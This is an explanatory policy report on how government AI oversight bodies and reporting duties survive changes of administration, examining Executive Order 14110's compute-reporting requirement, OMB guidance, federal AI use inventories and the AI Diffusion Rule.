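# Durability of government AI oversight bodies and reporting rules across changes of administration

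## Why continuity matters and what it takes to undo each kind of rule

Government oversight of advanced AI consists mainly of public bodies that test AI models and rules that require developers to report on them. Most of it dates from 2023 or later. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed AI companies to share the results of certain safety tests with the federal government. Around the same time, Britain and the United States each founded an AI Safety Institute, both since renamed, to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Neither Congress nor Parliament voted to create the reporting requirement or the institutes.

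An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to federal agencies, and any later president can revoke it by signing another. Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Joe Biden's order on AI, on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. It was one of many orders he revoked, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's client note, *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). Treisman (2025), in *Trump is signing a flurry of executive orders. Here's how those work*, counted 78 of Biden's executive actions that Trump rescinded within hours of the inauguration. A statute, a law passed by a legislature, lasts longer in principle because only a later law can repeal it.

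The changes of government at issue are these:

- 5 July 2024, United Kingdom: Keir Starmer's Labour government replaced Rishi Sunak's Conservative one.
- 20 January 2025, United States: Trump, a Republican, succeeded Biden, a Democrat.
- 20 July 2026, United Kingdom: Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer, with Labour still in power.
- 3 January 2027, United States: a new Congress convenes with Democratic majorities in both chambers, while Trump remains president.

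Most of the cases turn on the handovers of July 2024 and January 2025.

### What a break in oversight costs

Safety standards can slip without anyone deciding to lower them. For example, a developer might accept a slightly worse test result because the schedule is tight. If nothing goes wrong, that result becomes the baseline for the next one. An anti-drift provision is a fixed threshold, repeated test or standing report meant to stop this gradual loosening.

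Suppose a law requires a developer to put the same 1,000 dangerous requests to its newest model every year and publish how many the model refuses. Over five years, the counts are 990, 980, 970, 960 and 950. Each drop is only one percentage point, which is easy to explain away, but the number of requests not refused has risen from 10 to 50. If the law also requires at least 975 refusals, the developer is in breach in the third year, even if people have got used to the decline by then.

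Suppose that a new government ends the duty after the first year and a later one restores it in the fifth, with a new set of requests. The developer reports 950. The model may have become less safe since the 990, or the new requests may be harder, and nobody can tell which because the measurements that would settle it were never made. A government can cause the same problem without a gap in reporting by changing what the test covers or which models it applies to.

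There are good reasons to change a test. AI models outgrow tests quickly, and a test that every model passes provides no information. Statisticians who revise a price index commonly run the old and new versions side by side for a while so that users can link the two. An AI testing body could do the same if it still exists when the test changes and still employs people who know how the old one worked.

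A company that thinks a reporting duty will end after the next election has less reason to build the record-keeping the duty requires, so a rule may work badly well before anyone repeals it.

### Seven legal forms, from easiest to hardest to undo

An anti-drift provision is only as hard to undo as the legal instrument that contains it. The times below are rough, and those for final rules come from studies of how long agencies take to make them.

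| Form | Who can end it | By what act | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Either party | Giving notice, or simply stopping | A day, or the notice period |
| Body created by a minister or secretary | The minister or secretary, a successor, or the head of government | An internal instruction or an announcement | Days to weeks |
| Executive order | The sitting president | A new executive order | A day |
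| Agency guidance | The agency that issued it | A notice of withdrawal | Days to weeks |
| Proposed rule | The agency, often on White House instructions | A freeze, then withdrawal | A day to freeze it |
| Final rule | The agency, or Congress and the president together | A new rulemaking, or a resolution of disapproval | Often 2.5 to 4 years by rulemaking; months by resolution |
| Statute | The legislature, in the US normally with the president | A new law | Months with the votes; without them, never |

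The ranking is only approximate in the middle. A new administration can revoke or withdraw an executive order, guidance or a proposed rule within days of the inauguration. A proposed rule is a draft that an agency has published for comment, so it binds nobody until it is finalized.

A voluntary agreement is the only form here that the developer, as well as the government, can end. When a minister or secretary creates a body by their own decision, they or a successor can close it, merge it or give it new work, so it may not survive even a reshuffle within one government. Both AI Safety Institutes began this way, inside existing departments.

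Executive orders stay in force after the president who signed them leaves, until a court strikes them down or someone revokes them. A president can revoke one "without delay and without consulting with the other branches of government", according to *Executive Orders*, a guide for members of Congress (Richards, 2021). Richards follows one small order through four presidents. In 1992, George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to post a notice telling workers that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's revocation in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed that in January 2009. Each reversal came within a month of the new president's inauguration. Congress seldom intervenes. One study that Richards cites found that it had modified fewer than 4% of executive orders.

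Revoking an order does not by itself cancel everything agencies did under it. Three days after revoking Executive Order 14110, Trump signed another order that required advisers to review all actions agencies had taken under the old one and identify those that conflicted with the new policy. National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* reported at the time that lawyers could not say whether final rules based partly on the old order would survive.

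An agency can normally withdraw guidance, which explains how it reads the law or plans to use its powers, without consulting the public. Proposed rules are just as vulnerable. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024), every recent president who took over from the other party, from Ronald Reagan to Biden, froze unfinished rules in his first days in office. These freezes have typically spared rules that a statute or a court requires, and they have not applied to independent regulatory agencies. A draft reporting rule is therefore less likely to be frozen if Congress ordered the agency to write it.

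Once a rule is final, an agency must generally repeal it through the same steps it took to make it: publish a proposal, invite comments, consider them, and publish a final text that usually takes effect at least 30 days later. The Legal Planet post *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports a study by the campaign group Public Citizen, which found that economically significant rules took about 2.5 years on average, counted from their first appearance on the government's regulatory agenda. GAO, the audit office of Congress, looked at 16 rules in 2009 and found an average of about four years, with a range from one year to nearly 14. At that pace, an administration may struggle to finish a rule within a four-year presidential term. Executive Order 14110 was issued less than 15 months before the next inauguration.

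An administration that wants to change a rule quickly can sometimes skip public comment. The law on rulemaking allows this for "good cause", which courts have read as something close to an emergency, and for rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, describe much wider use of these exceptions. They cite a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists in which about 31% of the final rules issued between 20 January and 31 July 2025 went without notice and comment. In 2026 a federal district court struck down parts of an immigration rule and rejected the government's broad reading of the foreign affairs exception, which officials might otherwise have been tempted to apply to AI rules justified by national security. The government has appealed. But a rule issued this way can take effect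 at once, so a reporting duty could be gone for months before a judge reviews the repeal, and a later court victory would not recover the reports missed in the meantime.

The other shortcut is the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which lets both chambers overturn a recent rule by a resolution that the president signs, using a fast track that avoids the usual obstacles in the Senate. A new Congress can use it on rules from the last months of the old administration. *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* (Hart-Curran, 2026) reports one use of the Act before 2017 and 16 in 2017. The total for 2025 was a record 22, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025*. For a reporting duty, this is worse than ordinary repeal because the Act bars the agency from reissuing the rule in substantially the same form. A later president who wanted the duty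 back would probably need a new statute.

Congress can also codify an order, giving a statutory basis to a duty or body that exists by executive decision. Richards gives the example of sanctions on Russia that began as executive orders. Because Congress wrote them into law, a president can lift them only by following the procedure in the statute. How much protection codification gives therefore depends on whether the statute allows a president to undo the measure, and on what terms.

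### Repealing a statute in Britain and in the United States

A British government holds office because it can command a majority in the House of Commons, and the same majority can pass a repeal. The House of Lords can amend most bills and delay them for about a year but cannot block them permanently, royal assent is a formality, and no court can strike down an Act of Parliament. A government with a solid majority can therefore repeal a statute in months if it is willing to spend the parliamentary time and its own members agree. A British statute mainly protects an oversight body from a minister's quiet decision, because repeal requires a public debate and a vote. A US statute can survive even a president who openly wants it repealed, because repeal must pass both the House and the Senate, and the president's party may control neither. Trump will be in that position from January 2027, after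 the elections reported in NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). In the Senate, a determined minority can also use the filibuster to hold up a contested bill unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to proceed.

The American hurdles also stop new laws. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) puts the Democratic caucus at 56 Senate seats in the new Congress, four short of the 60 needed to pass a contested bill and 11 short of the 67 needed to override a veto. Until January 2029, putting an AI testing body into statute or repealing one will therefore require the agreement of both Trump and the Democrats.

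The filibuster is a Senate practice that a bare majority of senators can abolish. Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026) describes Trump pressing Republican senators to do so to pass a voter identification bill. At least four members of the incoming Democratic caucus oppose outright abolition. Without the filibuster, a party that held the presidency and both chambers could repeal a statute almost as easily as a British government can.

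### Authorization and appropriation

Congress normally authorizes a body in one law and funds it in another, as *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno 2023) explains in detail. An authorization permits the body to exist and act, either permanently or until a set date. An appropriation provides the money, usually for a single year, so even a permanently authorized body generally needs a new appropriation each year.

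A body needs both an authorization and an appropriation to be secure, though it can run on an appropriation alone. The requirement to authorize a program before funding it comes from House and Senate rules, not the Constitution, and Congress can fund a program it never authorized. The appropriation then "carries its own authorization", but only for as long as the money is available. Under House rules, an executive order alone does not count as authorization, so any member can object to funding that has no other basis, unless the House has waived the rule. A body founded by a secretary can usually avoid this problem by using its parent department's general legal authority and budget. This works well while the department's leaders support the body, but they can also spend the money on something else.

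An agency can also have the opposite problem, authorization without money. If Congress has told an agency to run tests or collect reports, the agency keeps that duty when its funding lapses, but it generally may not use money meant for other purposes to carry it out. Congress can also cut off funds on purpose. Spending laws passed between 1997 and 2009 repeatedly barred any money for a legal examining unit that Franklin Roosevelt had provided for by executive order in 1943. Congress can likewise leave a final rule in force but forbid the agency to spend anything on enforcing it, normally for one fiscal year at a time.

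### Four ways for oversight to end or weaken

Formal revocation is only one possible outcome of a change of government. The others leave the legal text alone, or most of it:

- Formal revocation: the order, rule or statute ceases to have force, on a date that anyone can look up.
- Change of mission: the body continues under a new name or with new priorities, and may drop some subjects from its testing.
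- Loss of money or staff: the mandate stands, but too few people remain to carry it out.
- Silence: the body exists, and may even have its budget, but stops publishing.

Revocations, changes of mission, cuts and halts in publishing can overlap, and one often leads to another, as when a body loses its specialists after a change of mission and then has little to publish. Outsiders can notice some of these sooner than others. A revocation appears in the official record, and a new mission is usually announced. Cuts show up in budget documents or press reports, sometimes months late. A halt in publishing is the hardest to date, because at first it looks much like a delay. A legal deadline for each report helps, because outsiders then know when a report is overdue.

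## The compute-reporting requirement of Executive Order 14110

The compute-reporting requirement in Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 is the clearest case of formal revocation. It required reports to the US government on very large training runs and computing clusters. Compute here means the number of operations used to train a model, or the number a cluster can perform per second. The Commerce Department carried out the requirement through a mandatory survey, then proposed a rule, which was still a draft when Trump revoked the order.

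### Who had to report, and what

The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed that they intended to, and from anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster.

The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model also had to be good, or easy to modify to be good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. These tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception.

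Developers had to report on three subjects, and to keep doing so:

- training under way or planned, and the physical and digital protections around it
- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers probe a model for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidance on red-team tests. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software exploits, attempts to influence events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not set a minimum test score or require companies to get the government's permission to release a model.

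Cluster owners had less to disclose: that the cluster existed, where it was, and how much computing power it had.

### The thresholds

Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it is built, so the order used compute to decide who had to report until Commerce could set its own technical conditions. Commerce proposed changes in September 2024.

| | Order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
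|---|---|---|
| Training run | More than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Speed of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, excluding gains from sparsity |
| Network linking the cluster | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Location of the cluster | A single data center | No single-site condition |

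Nvidia's H100, the leading training chip of 2023, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. A cluster would need about 100,000 of these chips to reach the threshold of 10^20 operations per second.

Chips in a real cluster spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. If this cluster achieves 40% of its theoretical speed, it performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second. A training run of 10^26 operations then takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, so the same cluster would reach it in about 42 minutes.

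The model threshold could also apply to a company whose cluster was too small to report. A developer with 50,000 of these chips would be at half the cluster threshold but would pass 10^26 operations after about 58 days. Officials would have learned from cluster reports who had the hardware for such a run before anyone started one.

The number of chips that triggers reporting also depends on how operations are counted. Chipmakers often advertise speeds that rely on sparsity, or skipping calculations where a number is zero. This can double the advertised figure and make 50,000 chips appear to be enough to trigger reporting. Commerce therefore excluded sparsity in the proposed rule. It also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations.

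### The Defense Production Act and the survey of January 2024

The requirement's legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives presidents broad powers over domestic industry for national defense. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) summarizes the Act's best-known powers, which let the president make companies put government contracts first and let the government support production with loans, purchases and subsidies. Section 4.2 of the order relied instead on section 705 of the Act, which allows the president to collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" and expressly covers studies of what American industry can do for national defense.

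Obama had delegated this power to Commerce in Executive Order 13603 of 2012, and Commerce had passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau already ran mandatory surveys of other industries, so it could survey AI companies without waiting for a new rule. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models.

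The bureau confirmed in the proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), that it had surveyed AI developers, and it described no other collection of information from them there. The Act forbids the government to publish the answers unless the president decides that keeping them secret would harm national defense. Outsiders therefore do not know how many companies answered, what they disclosed, or whether officials used the information. At least one round of reporting took place before January 2025, but the public has no baseline from it.

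### The proposed rule of September 2024

The survey provided a snapshot. To get regular reports, the bureau proposed a rule on 11 September 2024, more than ten months after Biden signed the order. It would have worked like this:

1. Four times a year, on the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company with a reportable training run or cluster would notify the bureau by email, including anything it planned for the next six months.
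2. The bureau would send questions covering the subjects in the order, plus anything else relevant to the model's safety and reliability or to national security.
3. The company would have 30 days to answer. If an answer was incomplete it would have 14 days to correct it, and it would have seven days to respond to requests for clarification.
4. A company with nothing new to report would still have to say so each quarter, until it had done this seven times in a row.

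For example, a developer planning to start a large training run in September 2025 would have had to give notice by 15 April. If officials had sent their questions promptly, they would have had the developer's answers months before the run began.

These regular reports could have guarded against drift, but the draft contained no fixed list of questions or tests, so the bureau could have asked something different each quarter.

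The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the 10^26 threshold. The reporting requirement therefore applied mainly to future models.

Comments were due by 11 October 2024, 101 days before the inauguration. In that time the bureau would have had to read the comments, settle the thresholds, decide how to store the data and publish a final text. That would have been fast for a rulemaking even under a supportive administration. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal the order, and Trump won the election less than four weeks after comments closed. Commerce did not issue a final rule before he took office.

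### Revocation and review

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, a list of rescissions described in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. On 23 January, he ordered a review through Executive Order 14179, which required agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy, or to propose doing so. If they could not finish immediately, they were to grant any exemptions that existing rules allowed.

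Little of the compute-reporting requirement was left to undo, because companies had already received the survey and Trump had frozen the proposed rule, along with other unfinished rules, on his first day in office.

It is unclear whether Commerce formally withdrew the proposed rule. Even if it did not, an administration that wanted the rule would probably have to propose it again, because the draft cites the revoked order as part of its authority and the comments on it date from 2024. Trump's June 2026 order on advanced models set up a voluntary scheme instead.

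### Whether the power could be used again

The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but left the legal power to collect them in place. That power comes from Section 705, which is part of a statute, and from a 2012 delegation to Commerce that did not depend on Biden's order. A commerce secretary with the White House's support could send AI developers another mandatory survey without a new executive order.

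The government still makes heavy use of the Act. *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reports that Trump invoked it for oil in October 2026. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) covers a dispute over AI in which the Act also came up. Industry surveys continue as well. The same Commerce bureau and the Pentagon will survey about 500 manufacturing entities about obstacles to additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), according to a November 2026 item on Newsroom America.

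But most of the Act, including section 705, is temporary. In December 2025, Congress extended these provisions to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A stopgap spending law then extended them to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported its signing in early September. Unless Congress acts again, the survey power will lapse on 11 December.

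A lapse would probably be short. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950 and at least two lapses in the last 40 years, one lasting about ten months from October 1990 and another in October and November 2025. A bill to extend the expiring powers to September 2031 passed the House Financial Services Committee by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, though the Congressional Research Service found no companion bill in the Senate as of mid-August. The bill would also let the government put its contracts ahead of other orders only in declared emergencies and disasters. This limit would not affect surveys, which a different part of the Act authorizes.

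### Is compute a good measure of risk?

The main technical objection to the requirement is that compute measures the size of a training run, not the danger of the resulting model. A very large model may be harmless, while a smaller one may be dangerous because its developer used better methods or trained it on specialized data or a stronger model's outputs. Some models also perform much better when they use more compute to answer a question, and a training threshold does not count that compute.

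This problem gets worse with time. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026, an eighth of the threshold. A developer could then build an equally capable model without having to report it.

Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that the threshold only determines which developers must answer questions, and that the questions then address risk directly. Compute is also one of the few things a developer knows before training starts, since it has to buy or rent the chips. Tests for dangerous abilities can't be run until a model exists, which is too late for advance notice. Because large amounts of compute are expensive, a high threshold exempts small companies and most university researchers.

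The order also required Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly. This answers part of the objection, but updates could loosen the requirement as well as tighten it. As methods improve, officials would have to lower the threshold to keep covering models of the same ability, which would bring in more companies. In its proposal in the Federal Register, the bureau noted that future updates might instead limit how many additional companies had to report. If Commerce had raised the threshold each time the industry grew, the number of companies reporting might have stayed the same while unreported models became steadily more capable. These technical revisions would have gradually loosened the standard, and few people outside the field would have noticed.

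A compute threshold is therefore a reasonable way to get early notice of the largest projects, but a poor way to find every dangerous model. The order partly addressed this problem with a separate threshold for models trained on biological data. The 10^26 figure remains in use after the order's revocation because California later put it into state law.

### Was the Defense Production Act the right basis?

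Critics also argued that Biden had read the Act too broadly. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, called important parts of the order "a significant overreach of presidential statutory authority" in a policy brief. It argued that the Act defines national defense narrowly and that earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible supply and production crises, whereas Biden was using it to regulate AI.

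Commerce first defended the requirement by citing section 705, which authorizes studies of industry and gives the president discretion over what information is necessary. The bureau argued that military equipment, signals intelligence and cybersecurity products already used AI, so the government needed to know which companies could supply advanced models and whether those models were reliable and secure against attack. The government also needed to prepare for enemies who might use such models, the bureau argued. It said test results on biological weapons or hacking would help officials decide which defenses to fund.

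The argument is stronger for the survey than for the rule. Asking an industry what it makes and how it protects those products is close to what the bureau already did elsewhere. A permanent duty to report every quarter, with open-ended questions about safety, looks more like regulation, even though the rule would not have told companies how to build their models. The Supreme Court had also ruled in June 2024 that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute simply because it is reasonable. But section 705 gives the president explicit discretion, and courts tend to be cautious about second-guessing national security decisions. No court ruled on the question before the order was revoked.

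Presidents of both parties have used the Act broadly. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, criticizes it as a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy. Past practice makes Biden's use less unusual, but it does not show that the use was lawful.

### How heavy was the burden?

The bureau estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. If 15 companies reported, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly eight weeks of full-time work for one person. This is a trivial expense for a company that can pay for 10^26 operations, even if the bureau's estimate was several times too low.

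Confidentiality is a more serious concern. The reports would have put the locations of large clusters and the security measures around valuable models in one place, making an attractive target for foreign spies. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. The Act's ban on disclosure would have stopped officials from publishing the reports but would not have protected them from hackers. Smaller databases with less detail would reduce the risk, but officials could learn less from them.

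### Would a final rule have lasted longer?

If Commerce had finished the rule, revoking Executive Order 14110 would not have automatically cancelled it. The draft also cited the Defense Production Act and the 2012 delegation, which both remained in force. Companies would still have had to submit a notification by 15 April 2025 unless the government had acted to stop it.

If Commerce had issued a final reporting rule after October 2024, the new Congress, in which Republicans controlled both chambers, could have overturned it under the Congressional Review Act. Commerce would have needed to finish the rule by about August 2024 to avoid this, and it had not yet published a proposal by then. A resolution of disapproval would also have barred Commerce from reissuing the rule, whereas the revocation of the executive order left a future administration free to try again.

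Even without Congress, the rule would have been easier to repeal than most. The Defense Production Act exempts regulations issued under it from the general law on rulemaking and normally requires only publication and at least 30 days for comment. A new administration could have proposed a repeal in February 2025 and completed it by summer. Meanwhile, it could have declined to enforce the rule, as Commerce did in May 2025 with an export rule from the same period.

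A final rule would also have been hard to enforce in October and November 2025, when the statute behind it had lapsed. So it would probably have lasted for months, long enough for one or two rounds of reports if Commerce had enforced it.

Commerce could also have kept the rule but required almost nothing under it. Under the draft, nearly all the substantive reporting depended on the questions the bureau sent after each notification. If officials had sent short, undemanding questions, companies would have had to do little more than send a quarterly email, and few outsiders would have known because the answers were confidential.

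## Other federal AI rules of 2023 to 2025: withdrawn, rewritten or kept

The compute-reporting requirement was one of several federal AI measures that Trump inherited in January 2025. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, had told agencies how to manage the risks of their own AI. Agencies were publishing yearly lists of their AI uses, and the Commerce Department had just issued a rule on exports of AI chips. Trump's officials rewrote the OMB guidance within three months and kept the lists. They refused to enforce the chip rule but did not formally repeal it until November 2026.

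### Guidance on agencies' own use of AI

OMB sets internal policy for federal agencies through binding memoranda. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024) covered AI that could affect people's safety or rights, such as software that controls access to benefits or estimates risk for the police. Agencies had to test such a system before using it, monitor it afterwards and train its operators. If they had not put these safeguards in place by 1 December 2024, they had to stop using the system until they did. A second memorandum, M-24-18 of September 2024, applied the same requirements to AI that agencies bought.

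OMB memoranda M-24-10 and M-24-18 stayed in force for 73 days after the revocation of Executive Order 14110, which had called for them. On 3 April 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 and M-24-18 with M-25-22.

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the text of M-25-21, differs from M-24-10 mainly on these points:

| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
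|---|---|---|
| AI that needs safeguards | "Safety-impacting" or "rights-impacting" | "High-impact" |
| Deadline for the safeguards | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| If a system falls short | Stop using it | Same |
| Chief AI Officer at each agency | Required | Required |
| Election security and education on the list of uses presumed to need safeguards | Yes | No |
| Duty of the Chief AI Officer to promote equity | Yes | No |
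| Yearly totals for AI uses left out of the public lists | Required | No equivalent |

The new name changed little, because "high-impact" covers most of what the two older categories did. With education off the list, an agency no longer starts by presuming that it must apply the safeguards to AI used there. It may still have to apply them, because the general definition includes AI with a significant effect on access to education.

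The new deadline was a larger concession, since it gave agencies that had missed the first one another 16 months. M-25-21 also exempts small, short pilot projects if the agency's Chief AI Officer approves them. M-24-10 had already let Chief AI Officers waive individual requirements, although National Law Review listed waivers among the main differences between the two memos. Under M-25-21, these officers must recertify each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons for it.

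Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, found more continuity than change between the Biden memorandum and its successor, M-25-21. They saw the two biggest changes as a more explicit focus on managing risk and a lower priority for bias and equity. Friedler worked on the Biden memorandum and so has some stake in its legacy, but the two texts support the conclusion. M-25-21 repeats much of the earlier memorandum, including its broad definition of AI, which excludes no system for being too simple.

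The tone did change. When the White House (2025) announced the new policies, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed bureaucracy and outdated purchasing for the slow adoption of AI. OMB now expects Chief AI Officers to "champion" their agency's AI goals and tells agencies to buy American AI where they can. An agency could therefore follow nearly the same safeguards with less enthusiasm. Quinn Anex-Ries, an outside analyst, told FedScoop that the guidance kept the core requirements "on paper" but that it was not yet clear how faithfully agencies would carry them out.

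#### What the statutes required

Two statutes barred OMB from withdrawing the guidance without replacing it. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, including how to reduce bias and unintended consequences. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 repeated the requirement and also covered contracts. OMB acknowledged in M-25-21 that the 2020 Act "required the issuance of this memorandum". Both the Biden and Trump versions cite the 2020 Act as requiring agencies to publish compliance plans every two years until 2036.

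But Congress left most of the content to OMB and could not make OMB act promptly. OMB issued the first guidance in March 2024, more than three years after the 2020 Act. By then Congress had asked for it twice, and Biden had also ordered it in Executive Order 14110.

The requirement to appoint Chief AI Officers had a weaker legal basis. OMB had cited Executive Order 14110 as its source, and that order had been revoked by April 2025. OMB kept the officers, citing two of Trump's orders instead. It also kept the minimum safeguards, although the instruction to write them had come from the revoked order.

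### Public inventories of AI uses

The inventories began with Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed in December 2020, near the end of his first term. It required agencies to list their uses of AI. Biden left the order in force, and in December 2022 Congress wrote the requirement into law in the Advancing American AI Act, part of that year's defense authorization law.

Each agency must update its inventory at least once a year, send it to OMB and post a public version. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Under M-24-10, the other agencies also had to identify which uses affected safety or rights, and explain the risks and how they were managing them.

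Federal agencies continued to publish inventories of their AI use cases after the change of president, but about 15 months passed between government-wide lists. The Biden administration had put a combined 2024 inventory online by mid-January 2025. Agencies began posting their 2025 inventories in January 2026, and OMB published the combined version on 14 April 2026, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

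Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a new total of 3,611 uses at 56 agencies. About half were in operation or on trial, and FedScoop reported that agencies had retired roughly 9%. The Department of Health and Human Services reported the most uses (447), followed by NASA (425).

The growth in the total is less certain. Government Executive compares it with 1,757 uses in 2024, an increase of 105%. CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) gives 2,133 for 2024, which makes the increase 69%, although the article reports a doubling. Late submissions may account for the two 2024 figures. The number of participating agencies is also uncertain. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counts 41 in 2025, not 56.

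Some of the growth may also come from better reporting. In an earlier audit of 23 civilian agencies, GAO recommended that 15 update their inventories to include required information and check the data against the guidance. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that reported uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, so the rapid rise began under Biden.

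The inventories leave out some of the most sensitive uses. M-24-10 partly made up for this by requiring agencies to report yearly totals for uses they did not list individually, including those at the Defense Department, and figures on whether those uses met the safeguards. M-25-21 kept the public inventories, but its section on them has no such requirement.

Agencies cite different legal bases for their lists. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* page cites the AI in Government Act and M-25-21, while the EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* page cites the Advancing American AI Act and Trump's 2020 order. In April 2026 the Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* page still cited Executive Order 14110 and M-24-10, though both had long been revoked. The duty to publish had several legal sources, so losing one did not interrupt publication.

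The statute requires the lists, but OMB tells agencies what to include, so the detail is easier to remove than the lists themselves. When Friedler and Selbst wrote in 2025, it was unclear whether OMB would keep asking about risks or return to the simpler format used before 2024. If it stopped asking, the public could learn less about each use even if agencies reported more of them every year.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

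Commerce published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office. It set up a worldwide licensing system for exports of advanced AI chips, with exceptions, and added controls on the weights of the most advanced models. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allowed Commerce to impose such controls but did not require this rule.

Commerce issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. It took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May.

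On 13 May, two days before that date, Commerce announced in a press release that it had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule and that it would repeal and replace it. The rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations, so a company that exported chips without one of the new licenses would still be breaking it.

#### Was the press release itself a rule?

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked GAO whether the Congressional Review Act applied to the announcement. The Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they can take effect. Commerce argued that it had only started the repeal process and explained how it would use its discretion in the meantime.

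GAO partly agreed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on 12 May. GAO found that the planned repeal was not yet a final action, so Congress had nothing to review. But the decision not to enforce was final, applied to every company the rule covered, and suspended their obligations. It was therefore itself a rule, and Commerce should have sent it to Congress.

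GAO distinguished this from ordinary choices about enforcement. In 2024, for example, it had reviewed a student loan grace period in which the Education Department delayed penalties, but borrowers still owed their payments and interest kept accruing. GAO found a closer match in its January 2026 decision on the National Credit Union Administration, which had used a press statement to drop a requirement that some credit unions report their income from overdraft fees. GAO had concluded that this was also a rule. On this reasoning, an agency that uses a press release to stop collecting AI safety reports should notify Congress too.

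The decision had little practical effect. When the law firm Pillsbury wrote about it, Commerce had not sent the announcement to Congress or indicated that it would. Even if Commerce had sent it, Congress could have overturned the policy only with Trump's signature or by overriding his veto.

It did leave exporters with a legal risk. Pillsbury noted that the government has five years to bring an export case and advised companies to keep checking their transactions against the rule. A later administration could in theory pursue exports made while the rule was still on the books, though companies would argue they had relied on the press release.

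#### Formal repeal

Commerce first attempted a repeal on 26 February 2026, when it sent a final rule to the White House for review, but it withdrew the rule about two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security repealed the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, 18 months after the press release, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The bureau confirmed there that it had never enforced the rule. Like the original rule, the repeal took effect on publication, with comments invited afterwards.

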